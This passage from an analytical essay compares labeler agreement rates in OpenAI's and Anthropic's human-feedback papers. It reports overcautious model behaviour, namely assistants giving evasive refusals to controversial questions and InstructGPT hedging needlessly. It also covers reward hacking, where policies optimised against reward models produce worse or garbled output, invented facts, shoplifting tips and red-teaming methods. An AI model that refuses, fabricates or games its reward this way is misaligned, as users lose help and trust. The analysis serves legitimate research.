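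This check went beyond counting matching choices, because the researchers compared the summaries with the articles. But they looked only at strong preferences in one direction, so they could not have found cases where labelers failed to notice a bad summary. They also read the labelers' explanations as they went, which may have made the ratings seem more reasonable than they would have to someone who hadn't read them. And a sample of 20 is weak evidence about the thousands of closer calls on Reddit posts that trained the model.

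### Agreement as a benchmark for the reward model

The researchers also used agreement among labelers to judge their reward models. On news articles, which the reward models had not trained on, the larger one agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time and the smaller one 62.4%. Two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so Stiennon and colleagues describe the larger reward model as nearly matching that rate.

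That comparison is fair, but a reward model might be able to score higher than 66.9%. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer one summary in a pair. Two labelers chosen at random would agree 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A reward model that always picked the more popular summary would agree with a random labeler 80% of the time.

If labelers split in the same proportion on every pair of news summaries, their 66.9% agreement would imply a split of about 79 to 21, and a perfect reward model could predict a labeler's choice 79% of the time. If some pairs had an obvious winner and the rest were coin flips, a perfect reward model could predict only 66.9% of choices. The real limit is somewhere in between, so the larger reward model may have had a lot of room to improve.

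On Reddit posts, the same reward model agreed with researchers 78% of the time, about as often as a labeler did, even though the labels it learned from matched the researchers' choices only about 73% of the time. This is possible because a reward model is trained on tens of thousands of labels, and mistakes in different directions largely cancel out. The model's agreement with researchers is also some of the best evidence that the labels reflected the researchers' standard, since the model had no other source for it.

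No one could have predicted the reward models' failures on unusual summaries from how often they agreed with people on ordinary ones. For a Reddit forum where users share embarrassing stories, the researchers added a pointless request for advice to the end of human-written summaries. The smaller reward model preferred the altered version about two-thirds of the time. The larger one usually avoided that mistake but did little better than chance at choosing between a post's title and the same title repeated twice. When the team trained policies very hard against a reward model, labelers judged the summaries to be worse even as their predicted scores kept rising, and some summaries ended in a garbled, profane demand.

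The researchers also tried using agreement to clean the training data. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which the labeler agreed with them about 80% of the time. They used only labels above that level to choose between reward models, but removing the other labels from the training data made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the labelers who agreed with them least did not help either.

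There are simpler explanations for this result than that agreement with researchers didn't matter much. A labeler who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time still sides with them nearly twice as often as against them, so throwing out that person's labels removes useful information along with the noise. The researchers had also already dismissed the weakest labelers, so the experiment compared good labelers with somewhat less good ones and doesn't show what would have happened without any screening.

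The finding is also limited because the researchers measured a reward model's accuracy by how well it predicted labelers' choices. If the excluded labelers had made the same mistake as those who remained, removing them would not have changed that score. To detect such a mistake, the researchers would have needed to test the reward model against their own choices or against facts they had checked.

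OpenAI released the model in September 2020 and published the comparisons later in its *summarize-from-feedback* repository. Each record includes an anonymous code for the labeler, the labeler's choice and confidence, and any notes the labeler wrote before reading the post. Outsiders can therefore find comparisons that several labelers judged and calculate agreement themselves. Later researchers have also relabeled some of the data.

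## InstructGPT (2022): agreement among labelers

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labelers to judge responses to almost anything a customer might type, whereas it had taught labelers on the summarization project to judge one kind of text by a written definition of quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to follow instructions such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". About 4% of customers' prompts asked for a summary. Nearly half asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement, and the rest included questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting.

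### Rankings from about 40 contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. They wrote about a fifth of the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training data. The rest came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing its models.

For each prompt, a labeler rated each of four to nine outputs on a 1-to-7 scale and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked the outputs from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs that seemed about equally good and told labelers to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

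The reward model learned from pairs, so the researchers split each ranking into every pair it contained. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. The researchers dropped ties. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, since a labeler who misunderstands the prompt may get many of them wrong at once. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together during training.

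### What the screening test required

Some customers' prompts touched on controversial or sensitive subjects. OpenAI wanted labelers who would notice harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so it tested candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged prompts and outputs that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
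- Candidates ranked several outputs for customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own labels.
- Candidates wrote responses to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
- Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers used "soft cutoffs" of 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on comparisons and an average writing grade of 6. They made the final choice subjectively, from anonymized results, so they could presumably still hire a candidate who fell slightly below one cutoff.

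The two 75% cutoffs may not have been equally hard to meet. Chance agreement is about 50% on comparisons, but on flagging it depends on the share of items that are sensitive. If a quarter of the test items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 75%. The researchers did not report that share.

OpenAI's announcement post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the screening only as a test of how well people identified and responded to sensitive prompts. The ranking test matters more here because it compared labelers with researchers on a task very close to the labelers' main job. Its 75% cutoff is also the only figure for labeler-researcher agreement on comparisons in the InstructGPT paper or its appendices.

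The researchers used that cutoff to hire labelers, and it doesn't measure the finished dataset. They did not publish the average score of the people they hired or how often those people later agreed with them. Some of the hires probably passed partly by luck, and the instructions changed during the project. For the summarization data, by contrast, OpenAI estimated that labelers matched researchers about 73% of the time on the comparisons that trained the reward model. The InstructGPT paper contains no direct estimate of how many of its labels were correct, in the sense that the researchers would have chosen them.

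### What the published rates cover

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same two companies without giving them a screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, plus or minus 1.3 points. On the chance-corrected scale, the two rates are 0.45 and 0.55.

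The margins are probably 95% confidence intervals, because that is how Ouyang and colleagues describe their error bars. The margins in the summarization paper, by contrast, are standard errors. The gap between the groups is 4.7 points, with a 95% margin of about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the published margins are right.

The margins of error may be too narrow. If the researchers treated every pair as independent, the margins imply about 3,400 shared pairs for the training labelers and 4,000 for the held-out group. A ranking of six outputs contains 15 pairs, so those totals could come from fewer than 300 shared rankings per group. The real uncertainty would then be larger, because labelers who agree on one pair in a ranking tend to agree on the others.

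These totals are back-calculations because the paper and its appendices do not include the number of shared prompts. The researchers also did not report whether the shared prompts came from the training data or the final evaluations, or how they turned two rankings into an agreement rate. They dropped ties when training the reward model but may have treated them differently when calculating agreement.

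The rule for counting agreement can make a big difference. Suppose one labeler ranks four outputs A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Another puts B first and A second, and ties C with D. They order four of the six pairs the same way, disagree about A and B, and differ on C and D only because of the tie. Their agreement rate is 67% if the tie counts as a disagreement and 80% if the researchers drop that pair. It is zero if the researchers count only whether the labelers picked the same best output.

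Rankings can also include pairs that are very easy to judge. Two labelers who always agree on which of four outputs is the worst, but order the other three at random, would agree on all three pairs that include the worst output and, on average, on half of the other three pairs, for an agreement rate of 75%. Real labelers surely agreed on more than the worst output, but a rate in the mid-70s is compatible with labelers who reliably spot a bad failure and whose preferences among decent responses have little in common.

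Outsiders can't settle these questions by recalculating the rates, as they can with the published summarization data. Ouyang and colleagues answered "no" on the checklist required by the NeurIPS conference when asked whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results.

### Why unscreened labelers might agree more

Surprisingly, the group that took no screening test had the higher agreement rate. The researchers don't explain why, so what follows is conjecture.

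The held-out labelers may have had easier comparisons. They produced no training data, so their shared prompts probably came from the evaluations, which included models of very different quality. When OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity, while InstructGPT gave a short explanation. Almost anyone would rank those two responses the same way. But most of the training comparisons were between outputs from models already trained to imitate good responses. If the training labelers' rate includes those comparisons, difficulty alone could account for the gap in agreement.

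A change in instructions could also have lowered agreement among the training labelers. They were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Labelers who joined only for the evaluations would have learned one set of priorities, while the training labelers had to switch, and some may have switched more completely than others.

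The screening might have lowered agreement. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive speech about many different groups, and people chosen for that reason might disagree more about sensitive material. But labelers marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. For those prompts to explain the whole gap, agreement on them would have to be almost 70 percentage points lower among the training labelers than among the held-out labelers, which isn't plausible. Innocent prompts can also produce sensitive outputs, so the effect could be somewhat bigger than this suggests, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

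Another possibility is that unscreened labelers relied more on simple cues, such as length or a confident tone. Two people who always choose the longer response will agree very often. A shared shortcut may also have raised agreement on the Reddit summaries in OpenAI's 2019 project. The researchers did not report how often the held-out labelers agreed with them, which would help test this explanation.

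Easier comparisons seem the most likely reason that the unscreened labelers agreed more often, since difficulty strongly affected agreement in the summarization project. This explanation fails if the researchers calculated both rates from the same evaluation prompts. Whatever the cause, the gap is a problem for anyone who treats agreement between labelers as a measure of quality, because it would imply that OpenAI should have trained on labels from the people it hadn't screened.

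### "Quite high" and "disagree on many examples"

Ouyang and colleagues interpret their agreement rate in two different ways. In the methods section, they call agreement "quite high" despite the complexity of the task, and compare their figures with the 73% agreement among researchers in the summarization paper. In the discussion, they cite the same rate, rounded to 73%, as evidence that their labelers "disagree with each other on many examples".

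Both descriptions are fair. At this rate, two labelers who each ranked nine outputs would put about ten of the 36 pairs in opposite orders. That is a lot of disagreement, though no more than one should expect on such a varied task.

The similar agreement rates don't show that InstructGPT's labelers were as consistent as the summarization researchers would have been on the same prompts. The researchers' 73% came from pairs of summaries written by the same small model, with ties excluded, while the InstructGPT rate comes from rankings, which may contain many easier pairs.

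The two descriptions also serve different arguments. The methods section addresses whether the labels are consistent enough to use, while the discussion addresses whose preferences the model learns and lists several influences besides the labelers. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees and so favored people in their networks.

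The researchers say they are not claiming that they, their labelers or OpenAI's customers are "the right source of preferences". On this view, higher agreement would not have made the labelers a better source.

Nineteen labelers responded to a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. All 19 agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. This is some evidence that labelers disagreed because they weighed the outputs differently, rather than because they found the task confusing. But about half the labelers didn't respond, and those who did may have misread instructions they thought were clear.

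The researchers list as a limitation that most comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor. They say more labels per comparison would help identify where people disagree, and therefore where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. They also doubt that the average preference is always the right target. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it may be better to give more weight to labelers from that group.

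When a comparison has only one label, the record doesn't show whether other labelers would have made the same choice. The 73% agreement rate doesn't show this either, because it is an average. It could come from a dataset in which labelers disagreed a little about everything, or from one in which they agreed on most prompts and were evenly split on a few subjects.

The less favorable interpretation is harder to find in the conference version. Ouyang and colleagues still called agreement "quite high" in the main text, but they moved the discussion of whose preferences the model learns to an appendix and removed the point about single labels from the main list of limitations. They probably did this to save space, but someone who read only the main text would think agreement was simply a strength of the data.

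### Separate evidence about truth

The researchers did not use agreement among labelers as evidence that InstructGPT's statements were true. They measured truthfulness in two other ways.

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. People judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The researchers report in the introduction to the original paper that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but later in the same paper they call the improvements "small but significant". The conference version replaces "about twice as often" with "more often". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for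 pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated the gains.

The other measure was how often a model made up facts in closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, where the response should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of these responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The second measure also came from labelers, who marked yes or no for whether each output contained made-up facts. These marks are still better evidence about truth than preferences are, because anyone can check whether a summary contains a claim that isn't in the article. The researchers reported no separate agreement rate for them.

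The results also show that learning from preferences did not improve every kind of truthfulness. Before training with the reward model, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations, which were responses written by labelers. OpenAI published this intermediate model's results alongside those of the other two models, averaged across model sizes.

| Model | Made-up facts in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
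|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Trained on demonstrations only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

The 17.2% for InstructGPT is a little lower than the paper's 21%, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. By either figure, InstructGPT made up facts more than twice as often as the model trained only on demonstrations, although it did much better on TruthfulQA.

One plausible reason is that the training instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness. A labeler who chose a fuller summary with an invented detail over a thin but accurate one might have been following the instructions correctly. Other labelers with the same instructions might well have made the same choice, so this could have happened without any drop in agreement.

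Under the instructions for the final evaluations, the accurate summary would usually have been the right choice. Labelers were supposed to prefer the more truthful and harmless output unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not intended for a high-stakes use such as medical advice. The same label could therefore meet OpenAI's standard for training but not its standard for evaluation.

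An example in the paper's appendix illustrates the conflict: someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and InstructGPT offers several tips. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to having prioritized helpfulness in the training data. A labeler following the training instructions could reasonably rank those tips above a refusal, but one following the evaluation instructions should prefer the refusal. Two labelers could therefore agree completely at both stages even though both reversed their ranking in between. The researchers write that they "really care about" truthfulness and harmlessness, so by their own account some labels that followed the training instructions may have trained the model toward the wrong behavior.

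### Tests on other groups of labelers

OpenAI ran two experiments to test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the preferences of the labelers who trained it. In one, the held-out labelers compared outputs from InstructGPT and GPT-3, and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

Unlike the results of the earlier summarization projects, InstructGPT's advantage did not depend on being judged by the labelers who trained it. But the test was easy to pass because GPT-3 was a weak baseline. In direct comparisons between the largest models, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Two groups of labelers could easily agree about that and still disagree about which of two good responses is better.

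The other experiment tested how well reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not trained on. The researchers divided the training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group once. Accuracy was 69.6% (±0.9 points) for labelers in the left-out group and 72.4% (±0.4 points) for labelers in the training groups, measured on comparisons kept out of training.

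The paper's appendix swaps these two numbers, giving the higher accuracy for the held-out labelers. The main text is almost certainly right, since it describes 69.6% as a small decrease, and a reward model should be more accurate for labelers whose choices it was trained on.

The reward model's accuracy was 22.4 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance for the labelers it was trained on, and 19.6 points above chance for new labelers. It kept almost nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing, so most of what it had learned was shared across labelers rather than peculiar to a few of them.

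The result is therefore good evidence that the labelers shared preferences, but not that those preferences were correct. All of the labelers had passed the same screening test and worked for the same researchers, so the fifth group would have shared any habit that OpenAI had taught or selected for.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they accidentally taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors that might matter. The researchers point out that the pumpkin would probably explode. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. They think labelers may have tended to reward hedging as a result, and that the reward model picked this up.

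If labelers in all five groups preferred hedged answers, a reward model trained on data from four groups would correctly predict the fifth group's preference for the hedged answer about the pumpkin. That would count as a success in the experiment, even though the plain answer was better.

The held-out labelers hadn't gone through the screening, so they might have been less likely to share this habit, but they came from the same companies and may have received the same advice about uncertainty. OpenAI concluded only that its models hadn't "solely overfit" to the training labelers. It called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

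## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022): 63% agreement with researchers

Anthropic's labelers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, lower than the headline figures for either InstructGPT or the summarization project. Anthropic chose its labelers mainly for how well they wrote and measured their agreement with researchers only afterwards, whereas OpenAI hired InstructGPT's labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers.

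### Labeling a live conversation

Bai and colleagues asked labelers to hold open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each model turn, the labeler saw two responses, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

In the helpfulness task, labelers asked for advice, information or help with a piece of writing, and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. This let them draw out the most harmful behavior they could, and the researchers counted the other response as the better one.

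Most of the paper's experiments used a "static" dataset of about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The two kinds of label often conflicted. A reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model) trained only on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa. If one response explains how to rob a bank and the other refuses, labelers can correctly choose the explanation as more helpful and the refusal as more harmless.

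The researchers expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into rules. They chose conversation for this reason, and mostly left labelers to decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

### Choosing labelers for their writing

Anthropic recruited US-based workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read their conversations, looking for sophistication and variety, and listed the labelers they wanted to keep. They vetted Upwork workers similarly lightly, and banned a few labelers whose work was very poor.

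The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of the model's responses. Writing was also easier to check than labels. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make a large dataset as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

Errors average out across labelers only if the labelers make different mistakes. About 20 people supplied most of the labels, so a habit shared by half of them could affect a large part of the data. Mechanical Turk workers, who continued to supply about 80% of the comparisons, also earned a fixed amount per task, which rewarded speed. OpenAI had paid its summarization labelers by the hour to avoid this.

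The researchers tried using agreement to judge the quality of labelers' work. They had labelers review one another's conversations and comparisons, because mixing benchmark items into everyone's work, as Scale AI had done for OpenAI, is difficult when every labeler is having a different conversation. Labelers who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated. Anthropic also kept updating its models, which changed how hard the comparisons were.

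Raw agreement rates are a poor way to rank labelers because they depend partly on what each labeler asks about. Someone who asks for pancake recipes will probably agree with the researchers more often than someone who asks about a contract dispute, even if both choose with equal care. But Bai and colleagues were testing whether agreement was a good guide to conversation quality, and a person can write an excellent question and then choose the worse answer. They did not report whether the labelers who wrote better questions also chose better responses.

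### What the 63% covers

To measure agreement, Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 comparisons from the part of the static dataset they had kept out of training. They made the same choice as the labeler in about 63% of them, or roughly 200. The standard error for a sample of this size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{320}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 58% to 68%. Agreement was therefore clearly better than chance. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger if several of the comparisons came from the same conversation.

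Bai and colleagues call this agreement "poor" compared with the two OpenAI papers. The InstructGPT figure isn't directly comparable because it measures how often labelers agreed with one another, and because both OpenAI projects had screened labelers for agreement with researchers. But Anthropic had already discarded comparisons in which the labeler expressed only the weakest preference, and without that rule its rate would probably have been even lower.

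The researchers suspected that their sample was unrepresentative because the reward model predicted labelers' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set. Chance could easily produce such a gap, since the accuracy of a model that is right about 70% of the time has a standard error of about 2.6 points on 320 comparisons. If the sample happened to contain unusually hard comparisons, agreement between labelers and researchers across the whole dataset was probably a few points higher than 63%, though still below 70%.

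Agreement may have been lower on the 22,000 helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic collected later from improved models. Its final reward model predicted labelers' choices 74% of the time on the earliest data, 70% on the next batch and 67% on the last. The researchers thought this was because better responses are harder to tell apart, as OpenAI had also found with summaries. However, they thought their labelers had probably improved during the project.

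A bigger problem is that Bai and colleagues did not report how often two researchers agreed with each other, which makes the 63% figure hard to interpret. If that rate was about 65%, the labelers were doing almost as well as anyone could, but if it was 85%, many labelers were either careless or looking for something different.

It is also somewhat unclear whose judgment should count when a researcher and a labeler disagree. OpenAI's labelers mostly judged responses to other people's prompts, but Anthropic's labelers had written the conversations themselves. If a labeler mentions a bad day at work, and the model offers sympathy in one response and a list of tips in the other, the labeler knows which was more welcome, while a researcher reading later has to guess. If the standard is what helped the person who asked, the researcher is more likely to be wrong.

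In Anthropic's red-teaming work, reviewers agreed slightly more with one another than with the labeler who had written the conversation. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an experiment in which three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated how far the labeler had succeeded in making the model say something bad. Chance-corrected agreement among the reviewers and the original labeler was 0.32 on a five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the original labeler raised the second figure to 0.55.

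These were ratings of whole conversations, not choices between two responses, but they suggest that people often disagreed about harm. Some judgments also required expertise, and the researchers were not sure that labelers knew enough chemistry, for example, to tell whether instructions for making a drug were dangerous. Harmlessness comparisons make up almost a third of the static dataset, so a random sample of 320 would contain about 100 of them. The researchers did not report separate agreement rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. They published the data, which allowed later audits such as *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) to examine the labels.

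### Why the reward model agreed with researchers more than labelers did

The researchers also compared their 320 labels with a reward model's choices. The reward model agreed most often with the labelers, since it had learned to predict their choices. But the largest version also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did.

As with OpenAI's summarization reward model, this is possible because random mistakes largely cancel out over many labels. If the researchers always preferred the clearer of two responses, and each labeler independently chose it 63% of the time, a reward model trained on enough labels could match the researchers' choice every time.

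Anthropic's reward model fell far short of this. It may not have learned the labelers' typical preference very accurately, and the researchers' own choices were surely inconsistent too. Labelers may also have differed from researchers in some consistent way, which averaging would not remove.

Averaging can even hide such a difference. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons, one response contains an impressive but false detail. Researchers always reject that response, but labelers choose it 75% of the time. In the other 80% of comparisons, labelers make the researchers' choice 72.5% of the time. Overall, labelers agree with researchers 63% of the time:

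$$0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.725 = 0.63$$

A reward model that always made the labelers' most common choice would agree with the researchers 80% of the time, much more often than the labelers did. But it would choose the false detail every time, while the labelers rejected it in a quarter of cases.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had a similar result with a model that had not learned from the people in the study. For this benchmark, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five ratings per response. Agreement between each person's ratings and the average of the other people's was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the average human rating was 0.58. The researchers read through cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed and tended to side with o3, perhaps because the crowdworkers had little time or knowledge of the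 subject.

### A test with answers chosen in advance

Bai and colleagues relied on what they call an "independent standard", rather than on agreement, to show that their reward models had learned to prefer helpful and harmless behavior. This was a set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written for an earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), with about 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and "other". Each comparison has one response that the researchers considered better.

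The reward model chose the better response 86% of the time. Google researchers working on the Pathways language model had reported an average human score of 75% on the same set.

This standard is independent of the labelers but not of Anthropic's researchers, who wrote both the questions and the answers. The reward model matched the researchers' choices 86% of the time when they had deliberately made one response better, but not much more than 63% of the time on ordinary comparisons. This suggests that many ordinary comparisons had no clear winner, and that the labels conveyed much of what the researchers meant by helpful and harmless.

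The reward model's lead over people is less impressive than it looks, because the 75% is an average for individuals, while a reward model combines many people's judgments. Even a majority vote of three people who were each right 75% of the time would score about 84% if their mistakes were independent.

Anthropic also trained the reward model on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training it on the labelers' choices. The language models it outscored in the paper had not had this extra training. Bai and colleagues wrote that the result "confirms" that the reward model had learned what they wanted from the labelers' data, but some of the improvement may have come from these other sources.

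The evaluation was also small. It contained 221 comparisons, and *Ensuring Safe and High-Quality Outputs* (2024) reports only 103 after removing repeated questions. The test also soon became too easy. By the end of 2022, Anthropic's models scored well over 90% on it, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper about replacing human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments. Anthropic wrote 217 harder comparisons for that project.

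### The election example

The reward model was confidently wrong on three of the original comparisons. In each, the researchers preferred a response that admitted ignorance, but the reward model gave a higher score to a thorough, well-written response containing misleading information.

In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The researchers preferred the response that apologizes for not knowing and suggests searching Google. The other response claims to have searched Google and found an explanation on USA.gov, the federal government's information site.

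The false explanation follows *Electoral College*, a USA.gov page, almost word for word except for three facts, so the researchers seem to have written it by altering that page.

| Subject | False response | USA.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Electors for each state | As many as its members of the House | As many as its members of the House and Senate |
| Total electors | 270 | 538 |
| Votes needed to win | 250, or nearly all of them | 270, or more than half |

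The false response ends by blaming the near-unanimity rule for gridlock in American democracy. Its numbers seem to support this, since 250 is nearly all of 270. A reader who remembers that the House has 435 members could catch the error, because the response's own rule would then give 438 electors, including three for Washington, D.C. Other readers would have to look up the facts.

The reward model made the wrong choice on factual accuracy. It is less clear whether the choice was wrong on helpfulness alone, because the false response correctly explains that electors choose the president and that most states give all their votes to one candidate. The modest answer is also honest only if the model really doesn't know how the election works. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* acknowledges that the honesty questions don't account for how much a model knows, and calls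 this a major weakness.

However, the false response also opens with a made-up Google search. In its detailed instructions, Anthropic warned labelers that the model could not look things up and that they should not reward it for pretending it could.

The labels may not have caused this mistake. Bai and colleagues point out that their reward models were trained only on responses written by models, while a person wrote this one. That training may not have prepared the reward model for such a carefully constructed falsehood. But labelers may also have taught it to reward confident detail, and their treatment of web addresses makes this more plausible.

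The reward model's confidence did not protect against this kind of error. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, when the model predicted an 80% chance that labelers would prefer a response, they preferred it about 80% of the time. It therefore reliably predicted what labelers would choose, even when they were likely to choose something false.

### Facts that labelers did not check

Labelers often preferred responses with dead links, although the detailed instructions from Bai and colleagues told them to treat links with great suspicion because the model "will very often fabricate websites that do not exist". The instructions also told labelers to check specific claims that seemed reasonable.

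The instructions included an example in which someone asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat. One bad response recommends a website. Another includes a statistic, marked in the instructions as made up, that 70% of owners with several pets have pets that don't get along. So a label that favored a response because of a dead link was wrong by the researchers' written standard as well as in fact. Labelers had to open a separate page to see these instructions, so some may never have read them.

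Bai and colleagues did not say whether the researchers tested links or checked other facts when labeling the 320 comparisons. Some of the 63% agreement could therefore come from researchers and labelers making the same mistakes.

Other mistakes are much harder to spot than a dead link. In another test, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. Labelers compared the writers' responses with those of Anthropic's models, and preferred the helpful and harmless model's responses 56% of the time. One question was about the origin of the word "gaol", an old spelling of "jail". The writer traced it to the Medieval Latin "gabiola" and the Old French "gayole", while the model gave "gaolium" and "gaolie". The researchers noted that most readers would probably need reference material to notice the model's mistakes.

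The researchers concluded that labelers stop penalizing errors once those errors become subtle enough, and that human feedback may therefore be a poor way to train models to be honest. Hiring more labelers would not solve this if none of them looked anything up. Training on the labels did seem to make the larger models somewhat more honest, since it improved their scores on TruthfulQA. The researchers thought this was probably because they had asked labelers to reward honest responses.

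*Constitutional AI* reports that labelers also favored evasive responses to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. Once someone had made an objectionable request, the assistant could keep giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation.

Most of these labels were probably correct under the instructions, because labelers had to choose the more harmful response and a flat refusal is rarely more harmful than the alternative. Each conversation then continued from the more harmful response, so the data also contained few examples of a model handling a harmful request well, for instance by explaining what was wrong with it. Anthropic later told labelers to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, and its harder evaluation included comparisons in which the evasive response was the wrong answer.

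## The figures side by side and what they imply about correct labels

The agreement rates in the four papers come from different pairings of judges, different tasks and different rules for ties.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler-labeler | 38 ± 2% (sentiment), 46 ± 2% (summaries) | 68.6 ± 1.7% (one model's summaries), 72% (training data) | 72.6 ± 1.5% (training labelers), 77.3 ± 1.3% (held-out labelers) | Not reported |
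| Labeler-researcher | 44 ± 5% (sentiment), 38 ± 5% (summaries) | 77 ± 2% (one model's summaries), 73 ± 3% (training data) | Not reported | About 63% |
| Researcher-researcher | 62 ± 5% (sentiment), 61 ± 5% (summaries) | 73 ± 4% (one model's summaries) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Options | Best of four | Two | Ranking of four to nine | Two |
| Ties | No tie option | Dropped if either person was indifferent | Allowed, but treatment in the rate not reported | Dropped, along with the weakest preferences |
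| Selection of labelers | Scale AI's benchmark items | Speed and agreement with researchers | Screening test (training labelers), none (held-out labelers) | Quality of writing and conversation |
| Outputs compared | Text from the original model | Summaries from one imitation model, or from many models (training data) | Responses to varied prompts, source models not reported | Responses in a conversation |
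| Sample size | 100 comparisons for rates involving researchers | Not reported | Not reported | About 320 comparisons |
| Meaning of ± | Not defined, probably one standard error | One standard error | 95% interval | None given |

The two margins of error are not directly comparable. Ouyang and colleagues print the summarization researchers' 73% ± 4 next to their own 72.6% ± 1.5, but the ± 4 becomes ± 8 when converted to a 95% interval. The summarization researchers' rate is more than five times as uncertain as theirs, though the printed margins make it look less than three times as uncertain.

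Ziegler and colleagues don't define the margins in their table of agreement rates. But a rate of 62% from 100 comparisons has a standard error of 4.9 points, so their ± 5 is probably one standard error.

### Which comparisons between papers are fair

The InstructGPT paper compares the agreement rate among its labelers, 72.6%, with a rate among researchers. A better comparison is the 72% rate at which summarization labelers agreed with each other on their training data. These two rates are almost identical, so the two groups of labelers still appear similarly consistent. The comparison is loose, though, because the InstructGPT rate comes from rankings and its treatment of ties is unknown. If Ouyang and colleagues had used the 68.6% rate for summaries from a single model, their labelers would have looked more consistent than the summarization labelers.

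Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is most comparable to the 73% ± 3 agreement between labelers and researchers on OpenAI's summarization training data. Both rates describe people choosing between two outputs, and both teams left out ties. The 10-point gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real.

That comparison fairly describes the two datasets, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's labelers were less careful, because the tasks and the selection of labelers also differed. The better-known 77% is a less suitable benchmark because it covers only one model's summaries.

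### Correcting for chance

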